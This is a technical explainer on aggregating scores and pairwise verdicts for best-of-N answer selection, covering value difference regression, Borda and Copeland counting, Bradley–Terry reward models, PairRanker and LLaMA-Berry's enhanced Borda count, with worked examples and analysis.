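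$$L_{\text{VR}}(f)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x_i,y_{ij})-r_{ij}\bigr)^2 .$$

Value difference regression (VDR) fits the differences between marks for the same problem:

$$L_{\text{VDR}}(f)=\frac{1}{n\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j<k}\Bigl(\bigl[f(x_i,y_{ij})-f(x_i,y_{ik})\bigr]-\bigl[r_{ij}-r_{ik}\bigr]\Bigr)^2 .$$

The nuisance b*(x_i) is part of both r_ij and r_ik, so subtraction removes it.

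An example adapted from their paper shows why this can matter. Suppose detailed solutions are always one point better than brief ones, but the marks for problem A are six points more generous than those for problem B:

| Problem | Detailed solutions | Brief solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A (nuisance 6) | one, with a mark of 7 | three, each with a mark of 6 |
| B (nuisance 0) | three, each with a mark of 1 | one, with a mark of 0 |

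A scorer might recognise whether a solution is detailed or brief but not which problem it answers. VR then gives each kind its average mark, which is (7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for detailed solutions and (6 + 6 + 6 + 0)/4 = 4.5 for brief ones. The scorer would therefore wrongly pick the brief solution to both problems. VDR uses the differences, 7 − 6 = 1 and 1 − 0 = 1, and learns that detailed solutions are one point better. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

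More data of the same kind does not help VR. In the proof, training chooses between the correct scorer and the one with scores of 2.5 and 4.5. With n problems, the probability that VR selects the correct scorer is at most e^(−25n/288), or about 1 in 6,000 when n is 100. VDR selects the correct scorer as soon as the data include one problem with both kinds of solution.

The failure occurs only when the nuisance varies between problems, the mix of solutions is uneven, and the scorer cannot represent the nuisance. A large network that reads the problem can learn some of b*(x), which would reduce the harm. Subtraction also removes only what is added equally to every mark. If the marks for one problem are stretched so that a one-point difference in quality becomes three points, the difference is still three points after subtraction. Lee and colleagues leave testing how well their assumption fits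 language models to future work.

### What the bounds say

Lee and colleagues prove upper limits on a scorer's squared error after subtracting the average for each problem, which leaves only the errors that matter for ranking. Suppose training selects from M possible scorers. Let F be the largest absolute score that any of them gives, R the largest absolute reward and σ² the variance of the noise in the marks. Let ε be the smallest mean squared error that any of the scorers achieves on the true rewards, nuisance included. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors in the terms that shrink with more data, the limits are

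$$\text{VR:}\quad 2\varepsilon+\left(\frac{F^2+FR}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta},$$

$$\text{VDR:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2+FR}{nm}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

The term 2ε stays in the VR limit however much data there is. In the example above, ε is 6.75 and comes entirely from the nuisance. The term FR can also be large when the nuisance produces large rewards. VDR divides FR by the total number of marks, nm, while VR divides it only by the number of problems, n, so with eight answers per problem the resulting term is eight times smaller for VDR. Both limits contain F²/n, so marking more answers to the same problems cannot replace adding new problems.

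For linear scorers, which compute a weighted sum of d features, neither method always has the better limit. Up to constants and logarithms, the limits are

$$\text{VR:}\quad \varepsilon+\varepsilon'+\frac{\sigma^2d}{nm}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2d}{(nm)^2},$$

$$\text{VDR:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2d_C}{nm}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2d_C}{(nm)^2}.$$

Here ε′ stands for further errors that the nuisance causes in VR, which shrink as the number of problems grows. d_C is the number of independent ways in which answers to the same problem differ, and is at most d. The factors α₀ and α_C grow when the data rarely cover some directions. α₀ depends on the features themselves, and α_C depends on differences between answers to the same problem.

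Suppose there is one feature, equal to 2 for 2% of answers and 1 for the rest. Then α₀ is about 1.9 and α_C about 5.1. Only 4% of random pairs contain one answer of each kind, and VDR can use only those pairs to estimate the feature's weight, whereas VR can use every mark. VDR thus removes the bias from the nuisance, but may have a larger random error when such pairs are rare. Conversely, a rare feature that belongs to the problem instead of the answer makes α₀ large but cancels out in the differences.

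### Three experiments on the training loss

A synthetic experiment varied the nuisance and the supply of useful comparisons separately. It used 200 problems with eight marked answers each. The answers fell into two groups, and the true reward depended on the group, but for each problem most of the sampled answers came from the same one. This table shows the regret of VR minus that of VDR, where regret is the average reward lost by not choosing the best answer. Negative numbers favour VR. The size of the nuisance is relative to the typical size of the answer-dependent reward:

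| Share from the rarer group | No nuisance | Nuisance 0.25 | Nuisance 0.5 | Nuisance 1 | Nuisance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | +0.0033 | +0.0157 | +0.0592 | +0.1978 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

With no nuisance, VR beat VDR at every share tested, as the theory predicts, but its advantage was tiny unless the rarer group was missing. At a share of 2%, only about 32 of the 1,600 marked answers came from the rarer group, yet VDR lost by only 0.004. A moderate nuisance hurt VR by much more than 0.004. Lee and colleagues also trained on mixtures of the two losses and chose the proportions by testing on held-out problems. As long as the data included both groups, the chosen mixture did nearly as well as the better of the two methods,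 and choosing it didn't require knowing the size of the nuisance in advance.

The second experiment used real responses to 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including GSM8K and MATH. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models marked them. Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on the Llama model's internal representations of the responses, using 800 prompts and between 2 and 512 marked responses per prompt. Each scorer then picked one of the 1,000 responses to each of the remaining 200 prompts.

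Which loss was better depended on the number of marks. VDR had lower regret with all three reward models when each prompt had at least 64 marked responses. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7% and 13.0% with two Skywork models and by 24.0% with ArmoRM. Few human preference datasets have close to 64 responses per prompt, so the result applies mainly when a program or another model supplies the marks. Regret here means a lower score from the same reward model that supplied the marks, not necessarily a wrong answer.

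The Skywork models learned from preference data, so their scores may contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which VDR would remove. This could explain part of the gain, but the largest reduction came with ArmoRM, and the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The third experiment tested final answers in mathematics. It used 1,000 problems from two American competitions, the AMC 12 and the AIME. A tree search had explored different next steps from each partial solution and recorded how often each step led to a correct answer. Lee and colleagues trained scorers either to predict these success rates, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, or to rank the better of two steps higher. The ranking version used a Bradley–Terry-style loss instead of VDR's squared differences. Each scorer then guided a small tree search by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 100 test problems:

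| Scorer | Trained on success rates | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| Small neural network | 10% | 13% |

Comparing answers in pairs came out ahead by one problem with the linear scorer and by three with the neural network. Each figure comes from a single run of the search, and an accuracy of 15% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

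## How the Borda count turns pairwise verdicts into a ranking

A pairwise judge that compares all N candidates for a problem produces a preference matrix, where P_ij is the judged probability that candidate i is better than candidate j. Best-of-N selection requires a single winner, which the Borda count can pick from this matrix. Jean-Charles de Borda presented the method to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770 as a rule for elections.

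Borda objected to elections in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, gave an example with 21 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

In an election with 21 voters and three candidates, A wins an ordinary vote with 8 votes to B's 7 and C's 6, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. Borda proposed giving three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. C then wins with 47 points, ahead of B with 42 and A with 37.

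He also showed that the same result follows from a separate election between each pair of candidates. A gets 8 votes against B and 8 against C, for a total of 16. B gets 13 and 8, a total of 21, and C gets 13 and 13, a total of 26. Each total is 21 below the candidate's points, because each of the 21 voters gives even a last-placed candidate one point. If last place earns zero points instead, a ballot gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. The voter would also support that candidate in a pairwise election against each of those rivals, so the candidate's points across all ballots equal its total pairwise votes.

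Borda preferred ranked ballots in practice because a large number of candidates requires too many pairwise elections. Barnett, in *The French Connection*, suggests that Borda may have included the pairwise elections to win over sceptics, since nobody disputes how to decide an election between two people. A pairwise judge never ranks all the candidates together, so the pairwise version of Borda's method is the useful one for it.

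### Borda scores and win counts

The Borda score of candidate i is the sum of its row in the preference matrix:

$$S_i=\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}.$$

Candidate i's Borda score is its expected number of wins if it meets every other candidate once. If P_ij and P_ji add up to 1, each pair contributes one point in total, so the scores of all N candidates add up to N(N − 1)/2.

The win count, or Copeland score, rounds every entry to a win or a loss before adding:

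$$W_i=\#\{\,j : P_{ij}>\tfrac12\,\}.$$

If the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per pair, the entries are already 0 or 1 and the two scores are equal. They can differ when the entries are probabilities, or shares of repeated verdicts. This example has four candidates:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Borda score | Win count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 3 |
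| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 2 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.95 | 0 |

A has the highest win count, and B has the highest Borda score. All of A's wins are narrow, but rounding makes each count as much as B's wins at 0.9. If the entries came from 20 verdicts per pair, A would have beaten B 11 to 9, and a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 20 about 41% of the time. Reversing that result would make B the winner under both rules. It would change A's and B's win counts by one point each, but their Borda scores by only 0.1 each.

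### When the two rules agree

A is the Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other one head to head, named after the eighteenth-century voting theorist the Marquis de Condorcet. A Condorcet winner always has the highest win count, because it has N − 1 wins and every other candidate has lost to it. It may not have the highest Borda score, but its score is always above the average of (N − 1)/2, because every entry in its row is above one half. There may also be no Condorcet winner, for instance when the verdicts form a cycle, whereas some candidate always has the highest Borda score.

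Under the Bradley–Terry model the two rules pick the same winner. If candidate i is stronger than candidate j, then i has a better chance than j against every opponent, so the strongest candidate has both the most wins and the largest row sum. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is enough. It requires that if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that a Condorcet winner then also has the highest Borda score. To see why, compare how the Condorcet winner a and another candidate i do against some opponent j. If i usually beats j, then a beats j at least as often, by transitivity. If i usually loses to j, a still does better, because a usually beats every opponent.

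The four-candidate matrix breaks this condition. A beats B, and B beats C with probability 0.9, so A should beat C with probability at least 0.9. The entry is 0.55. This could happen if B, C and D all used the same method and were easy to compare, while A used a different method that the judge found hard to compare with theirs. The condition often fails in other fields too. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013), every test problem built from a set of 64 search-engine ranking functions violated it.

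### Which winner to prefer

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues for the Borda count with an extreme example. One candidate is the Condorcet winner because it is favored against every other, but only with probability 0.51. A second candidate beats the first with probability 0.49 and is certain to beat all the rest. With 16 candidates, the first has a Borda score of 7.65 and the second has 14.49.

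The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces a less lopsided example from Condorcet, with 81 voters. A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and also beats C, but B has 109 Borda points to A's 101. The mathematician Donald Saari defends B by setting aside 33 voters whose rankings balance because each candidate comes first, second and third equally often. Among the other 48, B leads A by 28 to 20. Those who favour Condorcet winners reply that a majority of all 81 voters still prefers A to B.

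To choose a correct solution from verdicts that contain errors, we want the candidate most likely to be the best. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) showed that this is sometimes the Borda winner, contrary to what Condorcet had argued. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* reports Young's result for the case where every verdict is independently right with the same probability. If that probability is close to one half, the Borda winner is most likely to be the best. If it is close to 1, the most likely is the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

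In the four-candidate matrix, with 20 verdicts per pair and all 24 rankings equally likely beforehand, B is more likely than A to be the best candidate if each verdict is right less than about 57.5% of the time, and A is more likely above that. This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge, but the matrix has entries of 0.55 and 0.9, which suggest that they are not.

### What adding up verdicts buys

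In mathematics, solutions are often simply right or wrong. Suppose R of the N candidates are right, and the judge picks the right one of a mixed pair with probability q. If both are right or both are wrong, it picks either with probability one half. The expected numbers of wins are

$$\text{right: } (N-R)\,q+\frac{R-1}{2},\qquad \text{wrong: } R\,(1-q)+\frac{N-R-1}{2}.$$

Subtracting the expression for a wrong candidate from the one for a right candidate gives

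$$N\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

R cancels, so a right candidate's expected lead over a wrong one doesn't depend on how many right candidates there are. The lead grows in proportion to N, which is how a round robin can make a mediocre judge better at selecting candidates.

That lead still has to overcome luck. With 16 candidates, one of them right, and q = 0.7, the right candidate expects 10.5 wins and each wrong one expects 7.3. A wrong candidate's total has a standard deviation of about 1.93, and the highest of 15 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The luckiest wrong candidate therefore expects about

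$$7.3+1.74\times1.93\approx10.6$$

wins, slightly more than the right one. Wrong candidates also take wins from one another, which spreads their totals a little further and raises the figure by about 0.1. The right candidate comes first a little less than half of the time. That is far better than the one time in 16 that a random pick would manage, but it is well below the judge's 70% accuracy on a single mixed pair.

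The odds of choosing a right candidate improve quickly when more candidates are right, because any of them may get the most wins. With four right out of 16, the top right candidate gets about 11.8 wins on average and the top wrong one about 9.8. The odds also improve with N, since the lead grows in proportion to N while the random spread grows only with its square root. A single right candidate among 64 averages 44.1 wins, against about 40.6 for the top wrong one, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for 16 candidates.

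All of these figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. A candidate's text is the same in all its comparisons, so a judge that overlooks a flaw once will probably overlook it again. If any two verdicts on the same candidate have a correlation of ρ, the variance of its total over n comparisons is multiplied by roughly

$$1+(n-1)\rho .$$

With 15 comparisons and a correlation of only 0.2, this factor is 3.8. The standard deviation almost doubles, and the luckiest of the 15 wrong candidates wins more than 13 comparisons on average. Adding candidates no longer solves the problem, because for large n the spread in wins grows as fast as the right candidate's lead.

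A persistent bias is worse. Suppose one wrong solution is so persuasive that it beats the right one with probability 0.6 and each of the other 14 wrong ones with probability 0.8, while the right solution beats each of those 14 with probability 0.7. The persuasive solution then averages 11.8 wins and the right one 10.2. Each additional wrong candidate widens the gap by another 0.1 wins on average.

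### How many comparisons counting needs

Shah and Wainwright (2015) proved in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* how well this kind of counting works for any preference matrix. They call the method Copeland counting, but it counts every win, including repeated wins against the same opponent, so it estimates the Borda score rather than the win count defined above.

Suppose the judge compares each pair r times, with independent results. Shah and Wainwright measure a candidate by its probability of beating a random member of the field, with a draw of itself counting as one half. This probability is (S_i + ½)/N, so it gives the same order as the Borda score. If the best candidate leads the next by at least

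$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{Nr}},$$

then the candidate with the most wins is the best one, except with probability at most N^(−14). Conversely, if the lead can be as small as one seventh of the square root, every method fails on some matrix with probability at least 1/7. This remains true even when the results follow a Bradley–Terry model. Fitting that model can therefore improve on simple counting by no more than a constant factor in the lead required.

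In the example with one right candidate among 16, the lead on this scale is q − ½ = 0.2, and the theorem requires 278 comparisons per pair, which makes the chance of error needlessly small. A version that allows one error in 256 requires 70, and even that is more than necessary. With five independent comparisons per pair, the right candidate wins 52.5 on average, and the highest-scoring wrong one wins about 44. The theorem covers only sampling noise, and repeating comparisons, like repeating scores, does not remove a judge's consistent mistakes.

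Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with a more elaborate method that fits a Bradley–Terry model. They simulated 500 items and tried to identify the top 125. Both methods succeeded when the data followed the Bradley–Terry model or Thurstone's. When a single item broke the pattern, by always beating the top quarter and losing to everything else, the fitted model failed but counting still succeeded. Counting was also about 100,000 times faster. It also did better on three sets of real comparisons, in which online workers judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano notes and the number of spelling mistakes in a text. Between 17% and 40% of the workers' answers were wrong.

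### Young's axioms

A different defence of Borda's rule starts from properties that a fair rule should have. Young (1974), in *An axiomatization of Borda's rule*, proved that it is the only rule with these four:

- Neutrality: renaming the candidates changes nothing except the names in the result.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, the combined group chooses it too.
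- Cancellation: if the voters split evenly on every pair of candidates, all the candidates tie.

Young's voters submit rankings, but a pairwise judge's verdicts can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Nitzan and Rubinstein's *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* allows voters with such cycles and replaces faithfulness with monotonicity, which roughly means that extra support never harms a candidate. The Borda count is again the only rule that meets all the conditions.

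Consistency matters most when a developer pools verdicts from several judges or rounds. Pooling adds the Borda scores, so a candidate that leads in every set must lead in the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can violate consistency. The win count is one such rule, so a candidate could come first with each of two judges and still lose when their verdicts are combined.

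### Copies can change the winner

Borda scores depend on which other candidates are present. If only A and B from the four-candidate example are compared, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding D gives A another 0.55 and B another 0.90, so B wins by 1.35 to 1.10, although the judge's verdict on A versus B has not changed.

Even a copy of a candidate already in the field can do this. Suppose Y beats X with probability 0.6, while X beats Z with probability 0.9 and Y beats Z with probability 0.75:

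| Candidate | Score with one Z | Score with two copies of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Y | 1.35 | 2.10 |
| Z (each copy) | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The second copy adds no information about X or Y, but it makes the Borda count include X's advantage against Z twice. Language models often repeat the same mistake, so many of a candidate's opponents may be near-copies of one wrong solution. The candidate's Borda score then largely measures how well it does against that mistake. Near-copies cannot change the winner under the Bradley–Terry model or strong stochastic transitivity, because one candidate then does at least as well as every other candidate against each opponent.

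Borda's rule violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting that requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters compare those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that this is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to the strength of voters' preferences. His weaker condition also lets the order depend on how many other candidates each voter places between the two, and the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several standard axioms. The argument is less convincing when some solutions are near-copies, because a language model's tendency to repeat itself has nothing to do with how strongly the judge prefers one solution to another.

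### Reward models as implicit Borda counts

A pointwise reward model trained on pairwise comparisons also tends to rank responses by Borda score, even though no one computes that score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a Bradley–Terry model that is trained on unlimited data with uniformly random pairs and can give each response any score.

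The reason is visible in the equation that the best-fitting strengths satisfy. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the Bradley–Terry curve and λ the weight, up to a constant, of a small penalty that keeps the strengths finite. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each response i,

$$\sum_{j}\sigma(r_i-r_j)+\lambda r_i=\sum_j P_{ij},$$

where both sums include i itself, at one half. The right side is the Borda score plus one half. The left side is an increasing function of r_i, and it is the same function for every response. A higher Borda score therefore always means a higher strength.

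Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the four-candidate matrix ranks B first, followed by A, C and D. With a negligible penalty, the fitted model predicts that B beats A about two-thirds of the time, although the judge preferred A 55% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry strengths can reproduce the whole matrix, so the best fit preserves the row sums but not all the individual entries.

Explicit Borda counting and an ordinary reward model are thus both meant to produce similar rankings, but they measure each candidate against different opponents. A round robin compares a candidate with the other N − 1 in the current sample, while a reward model estimates how well it would fare against the responses in the model's training data. Real reward models follow the theorem only approximately, because their training data includes so few comparisons per response.

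Siththaranjan and colleagues mainly studied what happens when people judge by different standards that the training data do not record. A response's Borda score is then its average percentile rank across those standards, which ignores how much better or worse it is than other responses. In a synthetic test, each option had a quality a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a to everyone, while the others were worth 2a to half of the judges and nothing to the rest. The average value is a in both cases, so an option with a = 1 is better on average than one with a = 0.7. But its Borda score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is only 0.55, while the other option's is 0.80. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

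They also trained reward models on a dataset in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of responses, one harmful and one safe, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label. A similar conflict could arise in mathematics if some labellers rewarded correct solutions and others rewarded clear ones.

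### PairRanker

An early system that applied these ideas to language models was PairRanker. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built it to choose among responses that 11 different models gave to the same instruction. It is a small pairwise judge with 400 million parameters, and it produces a confidence s_ij that is positive when it prefers response i to response j. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and its default rule gives response i the score

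$$\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ij}-s_{ji}).$$

Jiang and colleagues call this MaxLogits, after "logit", the term for a network's output before it is converted to a probability. They also tested MaxWins, which counts wins across both orders, and a single pass through the candidates, which requires less compute.

MaxLogits resembles the Borda score but doesn't limit how much one comparison can contribute. On the log-odds scale, a probability of 0.9 becomes 2.2 and a probability of 0.999 becomes 6.9, so one overconfident verdict can outweigh several ordinary ones. If the confidences were exact Bradley–Terry log-odds, r_i − r_j, row i would sum to N·r_i minus a constant shared by all rows, and the ranking would match Borda's.

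On 5,000 test instructions, ChatGPT compared all the responses in pairs and ranked them by number of wins. PairRanker's choices had an average rank of 3.20, where 1 is best. Two pointwise rankers averaged 3.50 and 3.66, and always using the best single model gave 3.90. Jiang and colleagues compared the aggregation rules on older language tasks, using measures of overlap with a reference text:

| Task and measure | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
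|---|---|---|
| News summaries from PEGASUS (ROUGE-1) | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| News summaries from GPT-3 (ROUGE-1) | 40.37 | 40.48 |
| Sentences from T5-large (CIDEr) | 15.91 | 15.86 |
| Sentences from GPT-3 (CIDEr) | 13.76 | 14.07 |
| Chinese–English translations from Opus-MT (BLEU) | 20.30 | 20.47 |

The paper describes MaxLogits as "much better" than MaxWins, but MaxLogits has only a small lead in these results and does worse on one of them. None of the tasks involves mathematics, and overlap with a reference text would be a poor guide to whether a solution is correct.

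## LLaMA-Berry and its enhanced Borda count

LLaMA-Berry applies pairwise judging and a form of Borda counting to competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues released it in October 2024, and their paper appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, writes the solutions without extra training. A judge trained from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 compares them in pairs. These comparisons guide a search for better solutions and rank the ones it finds.

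### A tree of complete solutions

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which grows a tree of possibilities and spends most of its effort on promising branches. Earlier systems for mathematics often made each node of the tree a partial solution and added one step at a time. In LLaMA-Berry each node is a complete solution, and each branch leads to a rewritten version of it. One round of the search, called a rollout, has four stages:

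1. The system selects a solution to improve.
2. The language model writes a critique of that solution, then a new solution that takes the critique into account.
3. The judge compares the new solution with others in the tree, and the system converts the verdicts into a score Q between 0 and 1.
4. The system moves the parent's score a tenth of the way towards the new solution's score.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second stage with a word problem about a runner whose new diet improves his speed by 10%. The first solution adds 10% to his old time of 40 seconds and gets 44. The critique points out the mistake, and the rewritten solution subtracts 10% instead and gets 36.

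To choose where to go next, the system follows the branch a from solution s with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a)+1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to s and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has followed that branch. The second term favours neglected branches. If s has had eight visits, a branch tried once gets a bonus of 2.02 and a branch tried four times gets 1.01. Since Q cannot exceed 1, the search would take the neglected branch even if the judge ranked it last and the other first. The judge therefore has limited influence on the early search. A pruning rule also closes a solution to further rewriting once it has two rewrites and at least one of them scores higher than the original.

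### The pairwise judge

The judge's input is a problem and two solutions, followed by the question "Is First Answer better than Second Answer?" Its preference probability is computed from the values it assigns to the words "Yes" and "No", so each comparison takes little compute because the judge doesn't write an explanation. In a speed test, 16 graphics processors ran the 8B model and four ran the judge. With 16 rollouts per problem, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K took 85 minutes, or about 77 processor-seconds each.

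Zhang and colleagues built the judge's training pairs from two datasets, one with process labels and one with outcome labels. PRM800K labels individual steps, so they assembled solutions from steps of different quality and marked those with better steps as preferred. OpenMathInstruct-1 labels solutions by whether the final answer is right, so they paired right solutions with wrong ones. After they removed anything that might overlap with the GSM8K and MATH test sets, 7,780,951 training examples remained.

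They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to give a preferred response and less likely to give a rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. Here the two responses are the words "Yes" and "No". Let ℓ be the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes" divided by its probability of "No", and ℓ₀ the same quantity for the frozen copy. When the correct word is "Yes", the DPO loss is

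$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}},$$

and when it is "No", the sign of β(ℓ − ℓ₀) is reversed. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the copy. If "Yes" is correct for a share p of pairs that look alike to the judge, the loss is smallest when

$$\ell=\ell_0+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If β is 0.1, a typical value, and the frozen copy has no preference between the two words, p = 0.6 leads to ℓ = 4.05, a probability of 98%. Training may stop well before that point, but it pushes the judge towards overconfidence. Summing the judge's raw probabilities could then give almost the same ranking as counting wins, unless a developer first multiplied the log-odds by β.

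The judge reads both solutions in one prompt, and nothing in its design makes its answers about A and B, B and C, and A and C consistent. It may even answer "Yes" to the same pair in both orders. The paper's formula for the preference probability, however, is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each solution a strength and so rules out cycles. If the judge followed this formula exactly, there would be no reason to compare pairs, since it could compute each strength from one solution.

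### From verdicts to scores

The system first rounds the probabilities to a matrix M of ones and zeros, where M_ij is 1 if the judge gives solution i at least a 50% chance of being better than solution j. It then computes the matrix's transitive closure, which records a win for i over j wherever a chain of wins leads from i to j. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that mathematical solutions have a consistent order, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

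Next, the system adds up each row of the closure and ranks the solutions by their totals. The paper calls this a Borda count, and the whole procedure an enhanced Borda count. Each total is a number of wins, including wins that the closure added to the judge's results. The term "Borda count" can also mean a sum of probabilities, as it does in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

If two solutions have the same total, the system goes back to the judge's probabilities and puts i above j if P(i ≻ j) is greater than P(j ≻ i). Finally it turns the ranks into a quantile score,

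$$Q_g(i)=1-\frac{\text{rank}(i)-1}{n-1},$$

where n is the number of solutions in the tree. With five solutions, the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. They are comparable between problems only in the sense that each describes a position in its own tree. The best of five wrong solutions still gets a score of 1.

The score used in the search blends this quantile with a local win rate, Q_l, that compares a solution with its neighbours in the tree. The original paper lists a blending weight α of 0.9 but gives two formulas that use it in opposite ways:

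$$Q=\alpha Q_g+(1-\alpha)Q_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q=\alpha Q_l+(1-\alpha)Q_g .$$

The first formula is more plausible, because a new solution has no rewrites yet from which to compute its local win rate. If the missing rate counts as zero, a new solution that ranks first in the tree gets 0.9 from the first formula and 0.1 from the second. The formula for the local win rate is also odd. It gives the share of a solution's rewrites that beat it, which is a loss rate, though it would be a sensible measure of how promising the solution is as a starting point.

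### How one wrong verdict erases the ranking

When the judge has compared every pair and its verdicts contain no cycle, the closure changes nothing. If A beat B and B beat C, then A must also have beaten C directly, because a win for C would have formed a cycle. If the verdicts do contain a cycle, the closure adds wins that contradict direct verdicts, since it adds a win for i over j only when the judge preferred j.

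The closure is useful only when some comparisons are missing. If A beat B and B beat C, but the judge never compared A with C, the closure can reasonably fill in a win for A. A growing tree could well have such gaps, but the paper describes a matrix that covers all the solutions.

A small example shows how much damage the closure can do. Suppose there are five solutions, from A, the best, to E, the worst. The judge gets nine of the ten comparisons right and makes one mistake, preferring E to A. The Borda scores below assume that it gave the better solution a probability of 0.8 in the nine correct comparisons, and gave E a probability of 0.55 against A:

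| Solution | Wins | Wins over others after closure | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 2.85 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2.60 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 1.40 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 1.15 |

The Borda scores put all five in the right order. The plain win counts tie A with B and D with E, and the direct verdicts break both ties correctly. But A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, D beat E and E beat A, so a chain of wins leads from every solution to every other. After the closure, all five have the same total.

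The tie-breaker then has to sort all five using the judge's original preferences, which form a cycle. A sorting program will still return some order, but the result depends on the order in which the solutions arrive. An insertion sort, for instance, takes the solutions one at a time and moves each up the list until it reaches one that beats it. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, D, E, none of them moves and the result is correct. But none of them moves if they arrive as E, A, B, C, D either, so the worst solution comes first.

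Mistakes between neighbours are less harmful. If the judge's only error is to prefer B to A, there is no cycle, and the two swap places. In general, if a single wrong verdict ranks a solution above one that is k places better, and k is at least 2, the closure ties k + 1 solutions, so it does more damage when the judge's mistake is larger.

With more solutions and an imperfect judge, such ties become the normal outcome. Take the earlier example of 16 solutions, four of them right, and a judge that picks the right one of a mixed pair with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. After the closure, one solution can be alone at the top only if it won all 15 of its comparisons. The chance that one of the right solutions does this is

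$$4\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3\times q^{12},$$

which is 0.7% for q = 0.7 and 14% for q = 0.9. In nearly all other cases, the verdicts connect all 16 solutions in cycles. They all tie about 99% of the time with the weaker judge, and about 85% of the time with the stronger one. Without the closure, the top right solution would have averaged about two wins more than the top wrong one, even with the weaker judge.

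A real judge may consistently favor some equally correct solutions over others, such as shorter ones, and would then produce fewer cycles than a judge that chooses between them at random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cycles occur and give them as the reason for the tie-breaking step, but that step can't restore the win counts that the closure has erased.

### What the pseudocode computes

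The paper's pseudocode describes a different procedure from its equations. It codes a win as 1 and a loss as −1, then goes through the solutions in the order listed. For each solution k, it checks every pair i and j. If i beat k and k beat j, it records that i beat j, and if i lost to k and k lost to j, it records that i lost to j. In both cases it overwrites the judge's result for i and j, whereas an ordinary transitive closure only adds wins and never turns one into a loss.

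In the five-solution example, the result depends on which solution is listed first:

| Listed first | Final ranking |
|---|---|
| A | E, A, B, C, D |
| B, C or D | A, B, C, D, E |
| E | B, C, D, E, A |

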